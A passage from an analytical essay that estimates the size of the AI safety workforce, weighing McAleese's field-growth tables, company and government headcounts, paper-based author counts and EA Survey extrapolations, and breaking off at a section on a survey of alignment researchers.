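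The European AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the EU's AI Act, is the largest entry in the table, at 50 FTE, and is harder to classify. It opened in 2024, so its staff are a real addition to the number of people working on AI policy. But only some of the Act's provisions concern catastrophic risk, and it also covers products such as hiring software and medical devices. McAleese tried to count only the share of each organisation's staff who worked on safety, so whether 50 is too high depends on how he arrived at it.

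The 2025 count also covers more kinds of work. In 2022 McAleese removed organisations that had no full-time researchers. The 2025 table lists 79 FTE under advocacy, including 20 at Pause AI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, and 10 at ControlAI.

The non-technical total rose by 403 FTE between the two tables. The 128 FTE at older organisations and the 19 at CFI that its employee would exclude account for 36% of the increase, or 49% if the whole of the European AI Office is added. So roughly a third to a half of the increase probably came from using a broader definition of who counts. The share could be lower, because some of the older organisations will have hired people since 2022.

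The count of non-technical workers grew by about 50–58% a year, from 86 to between 292 and 342, if a narrow boundary is used in both years. It grew by 32% a year, from 214 to 489, if a wide boundary is used in both years and the older organisations are assumed to have been their 2025 size throughout. The published figure of 71% a year compares a narrow count with a wide one. The non-technical count more than doubled in three years when either boundary is used consistently.

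McAleese also cites Google Scholar profiles as evidence for rapid growth. He found about 45 researchers who listed "AI governance" as one of their subjects in 2022, and more than 300 in 2025. But people choose these labels themselves, and the phrase became fashionable in those years, so an established scholar of technology law could have added it without changing what they study.

### Readers' objections

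A researcher at CHAI made the most thorough criticism in the discussion of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, arguing that the post really counted people at AI safety organisations. The researcher expected the academics it missed, some of whom work almost entirely on safety, to outnumber the staff it wrongly included.

McAleese accepted this and said he might add an "Other" category for people who spend only part of their time on safety.

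The same critic, who worked at CHAI, thought its 2025 entry should be about 18, not 10. The entry had been 30 in 2022, then fell to 25 after a reader pointed out that many people on CHAI's website do not do safety research. The other entries may be similarly unreliable. An error of this size in one entry changes the total very little, but underestimating every academic group by the same proportion would change it a good deal.

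Chinese researchers are also undercounted. The technical table has one Chinese entry, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University with 10 FTE, and the critic pointed out that even institutes with AI safety in their names were missing. McAleese asked readers to send him organisations he had overlooked. Another reader supplied some and believed there were dozens more. McAleese had found none of them in his search and promised to work on adding them.

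McAleese was also willing to revise his figures for the broad institutes. He told the CFI employee that he had guessed what fraction of each organisation's staff worked on safety and might have guessed too high in some cases. He said he could lower CFI's figure, but it is still 25 in the corrected table.

One reader used McAleese's revisions to estimate how many people his count still misses. The second post shows more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the first showed fewer than 50. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had already been working for years, the current figure is probably also too low and should be 50–100% higher.

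McAleese replied that he had added organisations and changed the rule for reconstructing the past. The rule change is enough to explain the revision for 2016. With straight-line growth, the 2025 list gives about 34 people for that year, still below 50. But the 2022 figures partly support the reader's suspicion. The 143 FTE at older organisations are 52% of the 277 that McAleese counted in 2022. Some of those people had not started by 2022 and others were in the "Other" row, so the gap was less than 52%. Only a gap of the full 52% would raise the 2025 technical figure from 604 to about 900.

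### Counting again in 2026

After the 2025 count, McAleese published a joint review of the year's technical research in December and a book review in January 2026, but no new figure for the size of the field. In March the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson gave a rough estimate for AI companies, writing in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. McAleese's entries for AI companies in both tables add up to 110.

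MATS commissioned a more ambitious count. In the spring of 2026 a contractor spent several weeks trying to find every organisation in AI safety, including those that train and recruit people, and to estimate each one's headcount and annual spending. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), the contractor's personal account of the work, gives no totals, because MATS owns the data and was expected to publish them in a formal report later that year. The notes do indicate how much the contractor's list may differ from McAleese's. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington policy group with 34 employees, is absent from his table, where it would be the third-largest non-technical entry if all its staff counted.

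The notes also describe problems that affect any such count. Funders often become leaders or advisers of the groups they fund. One person held senior positions at four organisations for this reason, and adding up staff pages would count that person four times. Contractors tend to be left out, and the contractor noted that nobody's figures included the person doing the counting. Many organisations turned out to be little more than a website that someone had set up and then abandoned. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which McAleese counts as 10 FTE, has no staff of its own. It is a network of existing institutions, so the people who do its work may already be counted under their own employers.

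Organisations with several causes were the hardest to count. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers, works on biosecurity, climate and global health as well as AI, and the contractor's estimates of the share of its work devoted to AI ranged from 10% to 25%. For a staff of eight, that would be 0.8 to 2 FTE. The contractor expects such cases to become far more common as concern about AI spreads to organisations that began with other aims.

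## Company, government and university staff that organisation lists miss

80,000 Hours gives no calculation for its estimate of "a few thousand people". Its only stated reason is that it suspects McAleese's figure of 1,100 leaves out everyone whose employer does not describe its work as AI safety.

That reason only partly applies to the list, because *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has rows for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the European AI Office and AI Now. If the total is too low, it is probably because McAleese underestimated the safety staff at these mixed employers, or because many academics work in groups that the list omits.

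The 2025 rows include about 110 FTE at the large AI companies, 140 in government bodies and 185 at universities, which adds up to 435. The other 660 are at nonprofits, training programmes and smaller companies. If the 660 is right and "a few thousand" means 3,000, the first three sectors would need to have 2,340 FTE, more than five times the number listed. For a total of 2,000, they would need about three times the number listed.

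Part of the difference comes from a wider definition. The 80,000 Hours overview of AI risks covers loss of control, but also seizures of power by small groups, AI-designed weapons and the welfare of AI systems. Its list of technical safety approaches includes information security and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. AI companies use this method on most of their leading models, partly to make them better products. On a generous reading, an engineer who uses it to make a chatbot more polite works on AI safety, but Hilton's rules exclude that engineer.

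### AI companies

*About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), an entry in The Verge's live coverage, summarises testimony from May 2026 by Zico Kolter, who leads the panel that oversees safety at the company. He was testifying in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The figure is the newest from inside a leading company.

According to Kolter, the safety systems team works on guardrails and evaluations, the preparedness team handles the company's framework for catastrophic risks, and the alignment team helps to train models in line with human values. He said the model policy team writes the "model spec", which sets out how the models should behave, and other teams carry out investigations. The Verge's entry does not include the number of people on each team.

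The figure of 200 is eight times McAleese's estimate of 25 FTE for OpenAI. Much of the difference must come from how safety work is defined, because some of these jobs have little to do with existential risk. OpenAI's safety staff may well include people who investigate scams run with ChatGPT, but Hilton would not count them. Even so, if only a quarter of the 200 worked on catastrophic risks, that would be 50 people, twice McAleese's estimate.

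An older count by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, used a much narrower definition. He told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of AGI and that only about 16 remained, which is close to McAleese's 15 technical FTE a year later. Kokotajlo and Kolter could both have been right if Kokotajlo counted only the people who study how to keep a future AGI under control and Kolter counted everyone with a safety job.

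Kolter's figure may already be hard to reproduce. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that work on biological and cyber risks went to the teams that build the systems. A biologist who tests whether a model could help someone make a pathogen may do the same work after such a move, but a count based on team names would miss them.

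OpenAI had reorganised its safety staff before, closing its Superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to The Next Web. Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the first two teams' research. A count of announced teams would therefore have been too low just after each closure, and possibly too high if it relied on an old list.

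The best available number for the leading companies together is the rough tally behind Olson's column of March 2026. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of the column, reports about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It lists roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined, compared with 80 in McAleese's tables.

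This evidence is second-hand, and Mentat notes that the column's counting method is undisclosed. The split between the companies also looks odd. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports that many people who follow the companies believe Anthropic puts more of its resources into safety than OpenAI or Google DeepMind does, and it set out to test this belief by going through the three companies' publications. If they are right, 170 is a low figure for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, unless the tally defined safety staff more narrowly for them than for OpenAI. If each of them had as many safety staff as OpenAI, the three companies would have about 600.

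Anthropic does not seem to have published a comparable number. Anthropic divides its safety goals into four areas, and a count could stop after any of them:

- alignment, meaning that the models do not cause harm of their own accord
- safeguards against dangerous use of the models
- security against theft, sabotage or manipulation of the models
- policy work on managing AI risks across the industry

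McAleese's 40 FTE for the company come mostly from the first area. Security is probably the hardest area to divide. Protecting models from theft could prevent great harm, but the engineers who do it presumably also protect customer data and the company's trade secrets.

The only figure for Google DeepMind is McAleese's 40 full-time equivalents, which one reader believes is too low. His tables have no rows for Microsoft, Amazon or the large Chinese developers.

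### Counting from staff profiles

If a company doesn't publish how many AI safety staff it has, its employees' LinkedIn profiles might be used to estimate the number. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach to look for machine learning researchers among the 3.3 million employees of 403 IT consultancies. They wanted to know whether these firms employed people who could do technical safety work. Two reviewers first judged 585 CVs by hand, and the team used those judgements to choose keyword filters and language models to sort the rest.

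The resulting estimator worked fairly well on the test CVs, identifying 79% of the machine learning researchers and rejecting 92.6% of everyone else. But for Anthropic, which had about 2,000 employees, its median estimate was 9 machine learning researchers, with a range of 1 to 26. Schons and colleagues call such results implausibly low. They explain that they had not run a language model on the individual Anthropic CVs, so the estimate relied on keywords and on starting assumptions suited to consultancies, where such researchers are very rare.

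Finding safety workers this way would be harder still, because they are a tiny fraction of the people who build AI. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* puts the number of AI developers in the United States at about 519,000 in March 2026. If 0.5% of them, about 2,600 people, worked mainly on safety, a classifier with the error rates that Schons and colleagues measured would find about 2,050 of them. It would also wrongly pick out 7.4% of the other 516,000, or about 38,000 people, so only about 5% of the people on its list would work mainly on safety.

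A better classifier would help, and statistical corrections can remove part of the error, but the corrected figure would still depend heavily on the exact error rate. If the true rate of false alarms were 7.9% instead of 7.4%, the classifier would wrongly count about 2,600 more people as safety workers, as many as there are actual safety workers.

An organisation list could miss many safety workers even if they are a small share of AI developers. If one in 200 of the 519,000 AI developers in the United States worked on safety, that would be about 2,600 people, more than twice McAleese's worldwide total. CSET's summary has no separate figure for safety, so readers cannot tell from it whether the real share is one in 200 or one in 2,000.

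### Government institutes

The 1,100 already includes 141 government staff (FTE). The UK's AI Security Institute has 75, the most of any employer in McAleese's two tables. The European AI Office has 50, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute) has 10, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has 5, and ARIA, a British agency that funds research, has 1.

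These numbers are McAleese's guesses from 2025, and nobody has checked them against official headcounts. The only other estimate for any of them is the forum participant's guess of 100 people for the British government, which is not far from McAleese's 75.

An official headcount would also need adjusting, because it would include the institute's lawyers, recruiters and office managers, most of whom Hilton would have counted as complementary roles. For the European AI Office, the share of staff working on catastrophic risk matters more than its total headcount. If half of its 50 FTE worked on catastrophic risk, the government total would fall to about 116.

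The gap is larger in Asia. Japan, South Korea and Singapore have government-backed AI safety institutes, but none appears in McAleese's tables. The total of 141 includes only the Beijing institute from China. Civil servants outside the specialised institutes are missing for every country. A ministry official who spends the year drafting rules for the most capable models does AI governance work by almost any definition, but a count of institutes would not include them.

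### Universities and their publications

Academics publish their work, so it should be possible to count them through their papers. This means deciding which papers are about AI safety, listing each person who wrote them once, and then estimating how much of each person's working time went into safety.

Each way of choosing the papers has faults. Keyword searches are easy to run but ambiguous, since "alignment" can also mean lining up two medical images. Choosing by venue works for AI ethics, which has its own conferences, but AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it. Choosing by laboratory finds the specialists but misses researchers like Marta. A language model can read each abstract and judge what the paper is about, but the result depends on the definition in its instructions.

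In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compare research on AI safety with research on AI ethics. They chose the safety papers mainly by laboratory, starting with their earlier open collection of peer-reviewed papers and adding work, including preprints, from 35 labs and individual researchers. This gave 1,780 safety papers up to 9 July 2025, alongside 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences. The preprints matter because much safety research is never peer reviewed. However, an author at an unlisted university would get in only through the older collection.

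Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model instead. To find out how far safety research deals with harm to Black people, they collected the papers that ten leading conferences had accepted from 2020 to 2025 and kept the 69,290 with usable abstracts. They defined AI safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, and put general robustness research in a separate class. This definition would probably include Marta's papers about tricking chatbots but not her papers about car cameras.

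A model first screened every paper by title and abstract, keeping doubtful cases, which left 3,172 possible safety papers. A related model then classified each by whether safety was a main aim or only a side note, and it was a main aim in 2,182. The number of these papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

The second stage is less certain than the first. When Silva and Oduro repeated it with another company's model, the two models agreed on 85% of papers, but much of that agreement could be due to chance because most papers pass. One of the researchers then checked 34 disagreements and judged the original model right in 29. Without this stage, their total would have been 45% higher.

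Their definition of safety is narrower than many academics' and wider than Hilton's. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers are mainly about biological risks, dangerous capabilities, deception by AI systems, or controlling a model that may be misaligned. Some interpretability research could help against existential risk, but an abstract seldom shows whether that was the purpose.

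### From authors to full-time workers

Both studies count papers, and neither gives a number of authors. It is hard to work out the number of people from the number of papers. If three safety papers appeared in one year, with four, three and five authors, they would list 12 names in total.

| Author | Papers | Share of working time spent on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Marta | A, B | 0.20 |
| First doctoral student | A, B | 1.00 |
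| Second doctoral student | A | 0.50 |
| Statistician who checked the analysis | A | 0.05 |
| Company engineer | B, C | 0.25 |
| Another professor | C | 0.10 |
| Third doctoral student | C | 1.00 |
| Two master's students | C | 0.20 each |

Three authors appear twice, so the 12 names belong to nine people. Their shares add up to 3.5 FTE, and only two of them work on safety full time. Counting all nine people would give about 2.6 times the FTE total and 4.5 times the number of full-time workers. Marta's share is 0.20 rather than 0.40 because her work on car cameras falls outside the definition.

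The count also misses some people, such as a doctoral student who spent the whole year on an experiment that failed and so has no paper. It misses academics who publish only on blogs or in law and policy journals, which the ten conferences do not cover. Papers also appear months after the work, so in a fast-growing field the latest list reflects an earlier, smaller workforce.

The same steps give a rough figure for the real field, but they rely on some guesses. If the 1,282 safety papers of 2025 had five authors each, and each author appeared on 1.5 of them on average, about 4,270 people wrote them. If 70% of those people worked or studied at universities, there were about 3,000 academic authors. At 0.4 FTE each, close to the average in the example, the total would be 1,200 FTE. If most were occasional contributors and the overall average was 0.1 FTE, the total would be 300 FTE.

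The number of papers is the only input to this calculation that comes from data. But even 300 is well above the 185 FTE in McAleese's university rows, which supports the CHAI researcher's criticism.

On the same assumptions, the 160 papers of 2023 would have had about 370 academic authors, so the number would have grown eightfold in two years. The 2,600 additional academics are unlikely to have all taken up new careers in that time. Many were probably language researchers who had already studied how to make text systems fail, and who turned to chatbots when other researchers did. They belong in a count of safety researchers, but few would have needed a safety organisation or the effective altruism movement to bring them into the field.

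### The sectors together

The table puts the available figures side by side. The university row counts only people at universities, to avoid counting company authors twice.

| Sector | Low (FTE) | High (FTE) | Date | What the figures include, and what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI companies | 110 | 373 | 2025 (low), March 2026 (high) | Low: McAleese's entries for Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. High: Olson's tally for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, as Mentat gives it. Missing: the companies' own figures, except for OpenAI. |
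| Government bodies | 140 | No figure | 2025 | McAleese's entries for the UK, the EU, the US and Beijing, unchecked against official headcounts. Missing: Japan, South Korea, Singapore, and civil servants outside the institutes. |
| Universities | 185 | 1,200 | 2025 | Low: McAleese's entries for university groups. High: 1,282 papers, converted with assumed numbers of authors and hours. Missing: a real count of authors. |
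| Nonprofits, training programmes and smaller companies | 660 | No figure | 2025 | The rest of McAleese's two tables. |
| Total | 1,095 | About 2,370 | | The high total uses the low figure where no high one exists. |

Measured in FTE, the field could be a little over twice as large as McAleese estimated, which only just reaches the "few thousand" that 80,000 Hours gives. Counting the 3,000 academics individually, instead of as 1,200 FTE, raises the high total to about 4,200 people. 80,000 Hours counts people, and its estimate is plausible if it includes academics who spend a day or two a week on safety. It would be right for full-time workers only if there were many more government and nonprofit staff than anyone has listed, or if safety work were defined to include a good deal of ordinary product work.

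Universities account for about four fifths of the difference between the low and high totals. New disclosures from the companies would matter less. Even if OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had 200 safety staff, the high total would rise by only about 230.

A small survey could make the university estimate much more precise. It could ask 200 randomly chosen people from 2025's academic authors how much of the past year they had spent on AI safety. If the answers had a standard deviation of 0.35 FTE, the average would be accurate to within about 0.05 FTE per person, or 150 FTE for 3,000 academics. The main risk is that people who care most about safety would be the most likely to reply, which would make the average too high.

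## Counting from the effective altruism side: the EA Survey

Besides using lists of organisations and papers, researchers can count the effective altruists who work on AI safety and compare that number with the size of the field. The main source for this count is the EA Survey, an online questionnaire that members of the movement have answered every year or two since 2014.

In 2022 this approach gave a larger number of effective altruists in AI safety than a separate count found in the whole field. McAleese's list of earlier estimates included a figure of about 2,000 highly engaged effective altruists in 2021, of whom 450 worked on AI safety. His own count of everyone in the field came to 363, which he rounded to 400.

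### Who answers the survey

Nobody has a list of all effective altruists, so the organisers cannot draw a random sample. They send the survey link through channels that effective altruists are likely to follow. In 2024, 29.4% of respondents came from a direct email, 18.5% from 80,000 Hours and 14.6% from Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists. The invitation in the movement's newsletter, which an organiser quotes in the discussion under *Announcing EA Survey 2022*, is open to anyone who identifies, "however loosely", as an effective altruist, including people who are very new.

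Marta, the robustness researcher who no longer calls herself an effective altruist, would probably ignore that invitation. The survey therefore counts people who identify as effective altruists and misses those who entered AI safety through the movement and then left it.

How respondents are recruited also affects the results. In 2024, 15.8% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours, or 11.5% excluding those who reached the survey through 80,000 Hours. The nonprofit steers its readers towards AI, so its referrals may raise the share of respondents who work on AI too.

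About 2,500 people who identified with effective altruism took part in the EA Survey in 2019, 3,567 in 2022 and 2,078 in 2024. The 42% drop from 2022 to 2024 could mean that the movement shrank, that the organisers promoted the survey less, or that people had tired of it.

Respondents place themselves on a five-level scale of engagement. The table shows the scale as it appears in *EA Survey 2019*, an analysis by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders. It also shows the number of people at each level, as far as this can be worked out from the analysis.

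| Level | What it means | Respondents, 2019 | Estimated people worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has heard of effective altruism | | |
| 2 | Has read a few articles, or spent about five hours on the 80,000 Hours website | | |
| 3 | Follows podcasts or goes to local events; sometimes considers the movement's principles in career or giving decisions | About 733 | 2,443–7,330 |
| 4 | Has gone to a big conference, applied for career coaching or organised a meetup; often considers the principles | 470 | 1,175 |
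| 5 | Is heavily involved, for example by helping to lead a group or working at an EA organisation | 456 | 1,140 |

"Highly engaged" usually means level 4 or 5. Levels 1 and 2 have no estimate because the survey reaches only a tiny fraction of the people who have merely heard of the movement.

### From respondents to a community

The analysts estimate the size of the community by dividing the number of respondents by the response rate. They don't know the response rate, so they estimate it by checking how many members of groups of known size took the survey.

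Rethink Priorities used several such groups. In a poll of staff who shared a chat workspace at three EA organisations, 11 of 28 people (39%) said they had taken the survey. On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, 1,522 accounts were active in the six months before May 2020, and 613 respondents (40% of that number) called themselves members. Local group organisers reported about 2,124 regular attendees, and 907 respondents (43% of that number) were members of local groups. At a response rate of 40%, the 926 respondents at levels 4 and 5 would represent 2,315 people.

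The close agreement between these rates is less reassuring than it looks. The staff poll had only 28 answers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to well over half. People who answer a workplace poll are probably also more likely to answer a survey than colleagues who don't, which would make the poll's rate too high and the community estimate too low. Organisers rounding up their attendance would have the opposite effect. The count of Forum accounts dates from eight months after the survey, when the site may have had more users.

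Using members of Giving What We Can, the pledge organisation, as the reference group would have given a very different answer. It had 4,400 members, of whom 843 (19%) appeared in the 2018 survey. If the same share of all effective altruists took the survey, there would be about 13,000 of them. Rethink Priorities set this estimate aside because many people who took the pledge have little to do with the community. That is a sensible reason not to apply pledgers' response rate to people who run groups and go to conferences.

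The analysts had no good reference group for level 3. They expected a lower response rate and tried values between 10% and 30%. Adding level 3 to the highly engaged gave an estimated community of about 6,500 people, with a 90% interval of roughly 4,500 to 10,000.

Benjamin Todd extended the estimate by a year in an October 2021 conference talk, 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*. About as many people called themselves highly engaged in the 2020 survey as in 2019, but the estimated response rate was lower, so he calculated growth of 13%. All of that growth comes from the change in the response rate. A fall from 40% to about 35% would produce it, and the evidence for the rate is hardly precise enough to detect such a fall. Todd's other methods gave growth estimates from zero to 30%.

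Growth of 13% implies about 2,600 highly engaged people in 2020. The survey team itself later estimated 2,700, with a range of 2,300 to 3,100, and one member thought further growth had probably brought the number to 3,000 or more. The round figure of 2,000 for 2021 was therefore somewhat low.

### Where the 450 came from

The figure of 450 people working on AI safety probably comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), in which Todd estimated how the movement divided its money and people between causes in 2019. The 2019 survey had asked people which problems they were working on. Among respondents at level 5, AI received the largest share of answers, 18%, followed by movement building with 15%. Todd applied the shares to a community of 2,357 people and got 430 for AI. The 450 may be 430 rounded up, or 18% of 2,500.

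tlevin's guess about the size of the field, also from 2022, used what seems to be the same 430, but as a number of survey respondents. It is an extrapolation from far fewer people. Only 456 respondents were at level 5, and 18% of them is 82. Sampling error alone would put the true share anywhere between about 14% and 22%, even if those 456 people were a random sample of the movement's core.

In October 2021 Todd added a correction. He had multiplied the share of level-5 people working on AI by 2,300, which was the number of people at levels 4 and 5 together. Level 5 alone had 1,140 people, which lowers the number of them working on AI to about 205. But Todd had also looked quickly at the answers from level 4 and found them so similar that he did not redo his tables. If the answers are that similar, 430 is still a fair estimate for the two levels combined.

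The figure of 430 is hard to interpret because respondents could name several causes and Todd rescaled the answers to add up to 100%. Suppose one person names only AI, another names AI and movement building, and a third names AI, biosecurity and rationality. AI receives three of the six answers, or 50%, so Todd's method counts 1.5 AI workers, although all three people work on AI. If each of them divided their time equally between the causes they named, AI would get 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.8 workers, so Todd's figure is only a crude estimate of full-time equivalents. If respondents named 1.5 causes on average, then 27% of them worked on AI to some extent, which would be about 630 highly engaged people.

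The date is also wrong. The survey ran in 2019, but the figure circulated as a fact about 2021, and readers may compare it with a count of the field made in 2022. The field was smaller in 2019. The literature review that Leech cited covered only about 110 researchers who had published that year.

### How 450 people fit into a field of 400

Dividing 450 by a field of 400 gives 113%, and dividing it by the older estimate of 300 gives 150%. A share can't exceed 100%, so the 450 cannot all be among the people counted in the field estimates. The mismatch is larger than 50 or 150 people, because some AI safety researchers have never been involved in effective altruism. If they made up a quarter of a field of 400, at most 300 of the 450 could be in that field.

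Students are probably a large part of the answer. A master's student who spends the year reading about alignment can truthfully say they are working on AI, but Hilton left out people who were still building skills. Only about half of the respondents in 2019 and 2020 had full-time jobs, and 17.7% of the 2020 respondents were undergraduates. Students were also at the top of tlevin's list from the Boston conference.

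The rescaling only partly corrects for part-time work. A programmer at a bank who writes about alignment two evenings a week, and does nothing for any other cause, would name only AI and count as one whole AI worker, but might be only a tenth of a full-time equivalent.

Others worked on AI full time but in jobs that the counts of the field left out. A recruiter at a safety organisation could give AI as their answer, and so could an engineer who worked mostly on products at an AI company. Hilton's very uncertain guess was that complementary roles outnumbered direct ones by two to one. People who ran local groups or courses explain less, because the survey offered movement building as a separate answer, which made up 15% of the level-5 answers.

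The count of the field was also too low. McAleese's 2025 tables include 271 full-time equivalents at organisations that existed by 2022 but were missing from his earlier list. If all 271 were already working in 2022 and he had counted none of them elsewhere, the field had 634 people that year.

The table shows how far each explanation goes when applied alone.

| Assumption | Effective altruists in AI safety | Size of the field | Share |
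|---|---|---|---|
| Figures as quoted in 2022 | 450 | 400 | 113% |
| Count level 5 only | 205 | 400 | 51% |
| Half of the 430 had full-time jobs | 215 | 400 | 54% |
| One in three of the 430 did the work directly | 143 | 400 | 36% |
| The field included all 271 missing people | 450 | 634 | 71% |

Each assumption removes the contradiction, so we can't use the contradiction to tell which one is right. The assumptions also overlap, since many students also work part-time, and applying all of them in full would leave very few effective altruists in the field. The assumptions about students and part-time workers have the best evidence. The row for level 5 shows the effect of Todd's slip, but it is a poor estimate of the real share because it leaves out everyone at level 4.

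Depending on the assumption, the same survey data are consistent with effective altruists making up a third or seven tenths of the people working on AI safety in 2022. None of this supports the conclusion that nearly everyone in the field was an effective altruist.

### Careers and causes in the 2024 survey

80,000 Hours noted that the 2020 survey did not repeat the question about people's current cause. The published career results for 2024 show how respondents try to do good but do not break the answers down by cause, so they cannot replace the 18% figure. They do help show who works full time.

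| 2024 respondents | Highly engaged (levels 4–5) | Less engaged (levels 1–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Main approach is full-time work on an impactful cause | 42.4% | 11.7% |
| Main career strategy is research | 22.1% | 14.0% |
| Main career strategy is government and policy | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| Main career strategy is earning to give | 9.8% | 21.4% |
| Average share of the movement's resources they would give to longtermist causes | 38.9% | 29.7% |
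| Average share they would give to near-term causes that help people | 29.6% | 45.8% |

Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Longtermist causes concern the distant future, and the survey's category included global catastrophic risks such as those from AI and engineered pandemics.

Even among highly engaged respondents, fewer than half said full-time work on a cause was their main way of doing good. The others were mostly donating, working part time or building skills. Among all respondents, 56.7% had a full-time job of some kind and 23.3% were students. Undergraduates made up 9.4%, about half their share in 2020, so a headcount based on the 2024 survey would include fewer beginners than Todd's did.

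Opinions about AI have changed more than the career results have. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* describes how global health and poverty dominated the early surveys. By 2024 AI risk had caught up, with about 70% of respondents saying that each of the two should be a top or near-top priority. For AI risk, 35% chose "top priority", compared with 30% for global health, 21% for animal welfare and 15% for biosecurity.

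Highly engaged respondents rated AI risk higher than the others did, and rated global health lower. In the discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a member of the survey team pointed out that in earlier results the two causes nearly tied across the whole sample, but highly engaged respondents strongly preferred longtermist causes. A sample with many newcomers would therefore make the movement look less interested in AI than the people who run its organisations are.

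The 35% is the share of effective altruists who prioritize AI risk, whether or not they work on it. An accountant, for example, might think AI risk is the most important problem in the world and donate to a safety charity without ever working in the field. Respondents could also give several causes top priority while working on only one of them.

Todd thought the most engaged people should be concentrated in AI and movement building. According to 80,000 Hours' account of his talk, he argued that a global health charity can hire good staff from outside the movement, whereas AI alignment had no established field to hire from and needed people who cared about the ideas. That reason weakens as AI safety becomes an ordinary career.

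### The general method and its weakest factor

The calculation behind the 450 can be repeated for any year:

effective altruists working full time on AI safety = size of the community × share working on AI safety × fraction of those who do so full time

Every factor in the 2024 estimate requires some guesswork. If the highly engaged community grew by 13% a year from 2,700 people in 2020, it had about 4,400 by 2024. If people left faster than they joined, as the drop in survey respondents might suggest, it could have been as small as 2,000.

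The share working on AI safety could be as low as 15%, near the bottom of the range for 2019. Forty percent is a generous upper limit, because it would mean the highly engaged put about as much of their labour into AI alone as they would ideally give to all longtermist causes. A full-time fraction of 50% to 80% seems reasonable. It should be higher than the 42.4% in the table, because that figure includes people who do no direct work on any cause.

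| Factor | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged effective altruists | 2,000 | 4,400 | 2.2 |
| Share working on AI safety | 15% | 40% | 2.7 |
| Fraction of those working full time | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Product | 150 | 1,408 | 9.4 |

The geometric midpoint is about 460 people. If the errors in the three factors are independent, they partly cancel and the range narrows to about 235–900. The share working on AI safety then accounts for just over half of the uncertainty (measured as variance on a logarithmic scale), and the size of the community for about a third. The estimate of the share is also the easiest to improve, because the survey's organisers could add a question asking which cause a respondent's main job serves and for how many hours a week.

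The calculation leaves out effective altruists at level 3. They are less likely to work on AI safety, but they may outnumber the highly engaged. If 5% of the 2,443–7,330 people at that level in 2019 had worked on it, they would have added 120–370 workers. A member of the survey team noted that organisations often hired people who were below level 4 when they applied.

### Two shares with the same numerator

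An estimate of 460 people still does not show what share of AI safety workers are effective altruists, because that also depends on the size of the field. A simple formula connects it with the share that the EA Survey can measure:

share of AI safety workers who are effective altruists = share of effective altruists who work on AI safety × (size of the movement ÷ size of the field)

Suppose the movement has 3,000 highly engaged members, 450 of whom work on AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the field at 1,100 full-time equivalents, treated here as 1,100 people for simplicity. The table shows what happens if either the movement or the field grows while the number of people in both stays at 450.

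| Situation | Effective altruists | AI safety workers | Share of effective altruists who work on AI safety | Share of AI safety workers who are effective altruists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3,000 | 1,100 | 15% | 41% |
| 1,900 outsiders join the field | 3,000 | 3,000 | 15% | 15% |
| 3,000 people join the movement to work on global health | 6,000 | 1,100 | 7.5% | 41% |

If many people join AI safety from ordinary machine learning, effective altruists' share of the field falls by almost two thirds, but a survey of effective altruists shows no change. The share of EA Survey respondents working on AI could even rise in years when effective altruists become a smaller part of the field.

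One forum commenter avoided this problem by assuming that everyone working on existential risk from AI was an effective altruist, then calculating what proportion of the movement they made up. That assumption sets the movement's share of the field at 100%. Measuring that share requires surveying people who work in AI safety, including those who would not take a survey addressed to effective altruists.

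## Asking AI safety researchers directly: the AE Studio survey and others

In early 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 technical alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 effective altruists. Neither write-up gives the share of the researchers who are effective altruists. But AE Studio describes its respondents in some detail, which helps in judging how well a survey like this could measure that share.

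### Recruitment and questions

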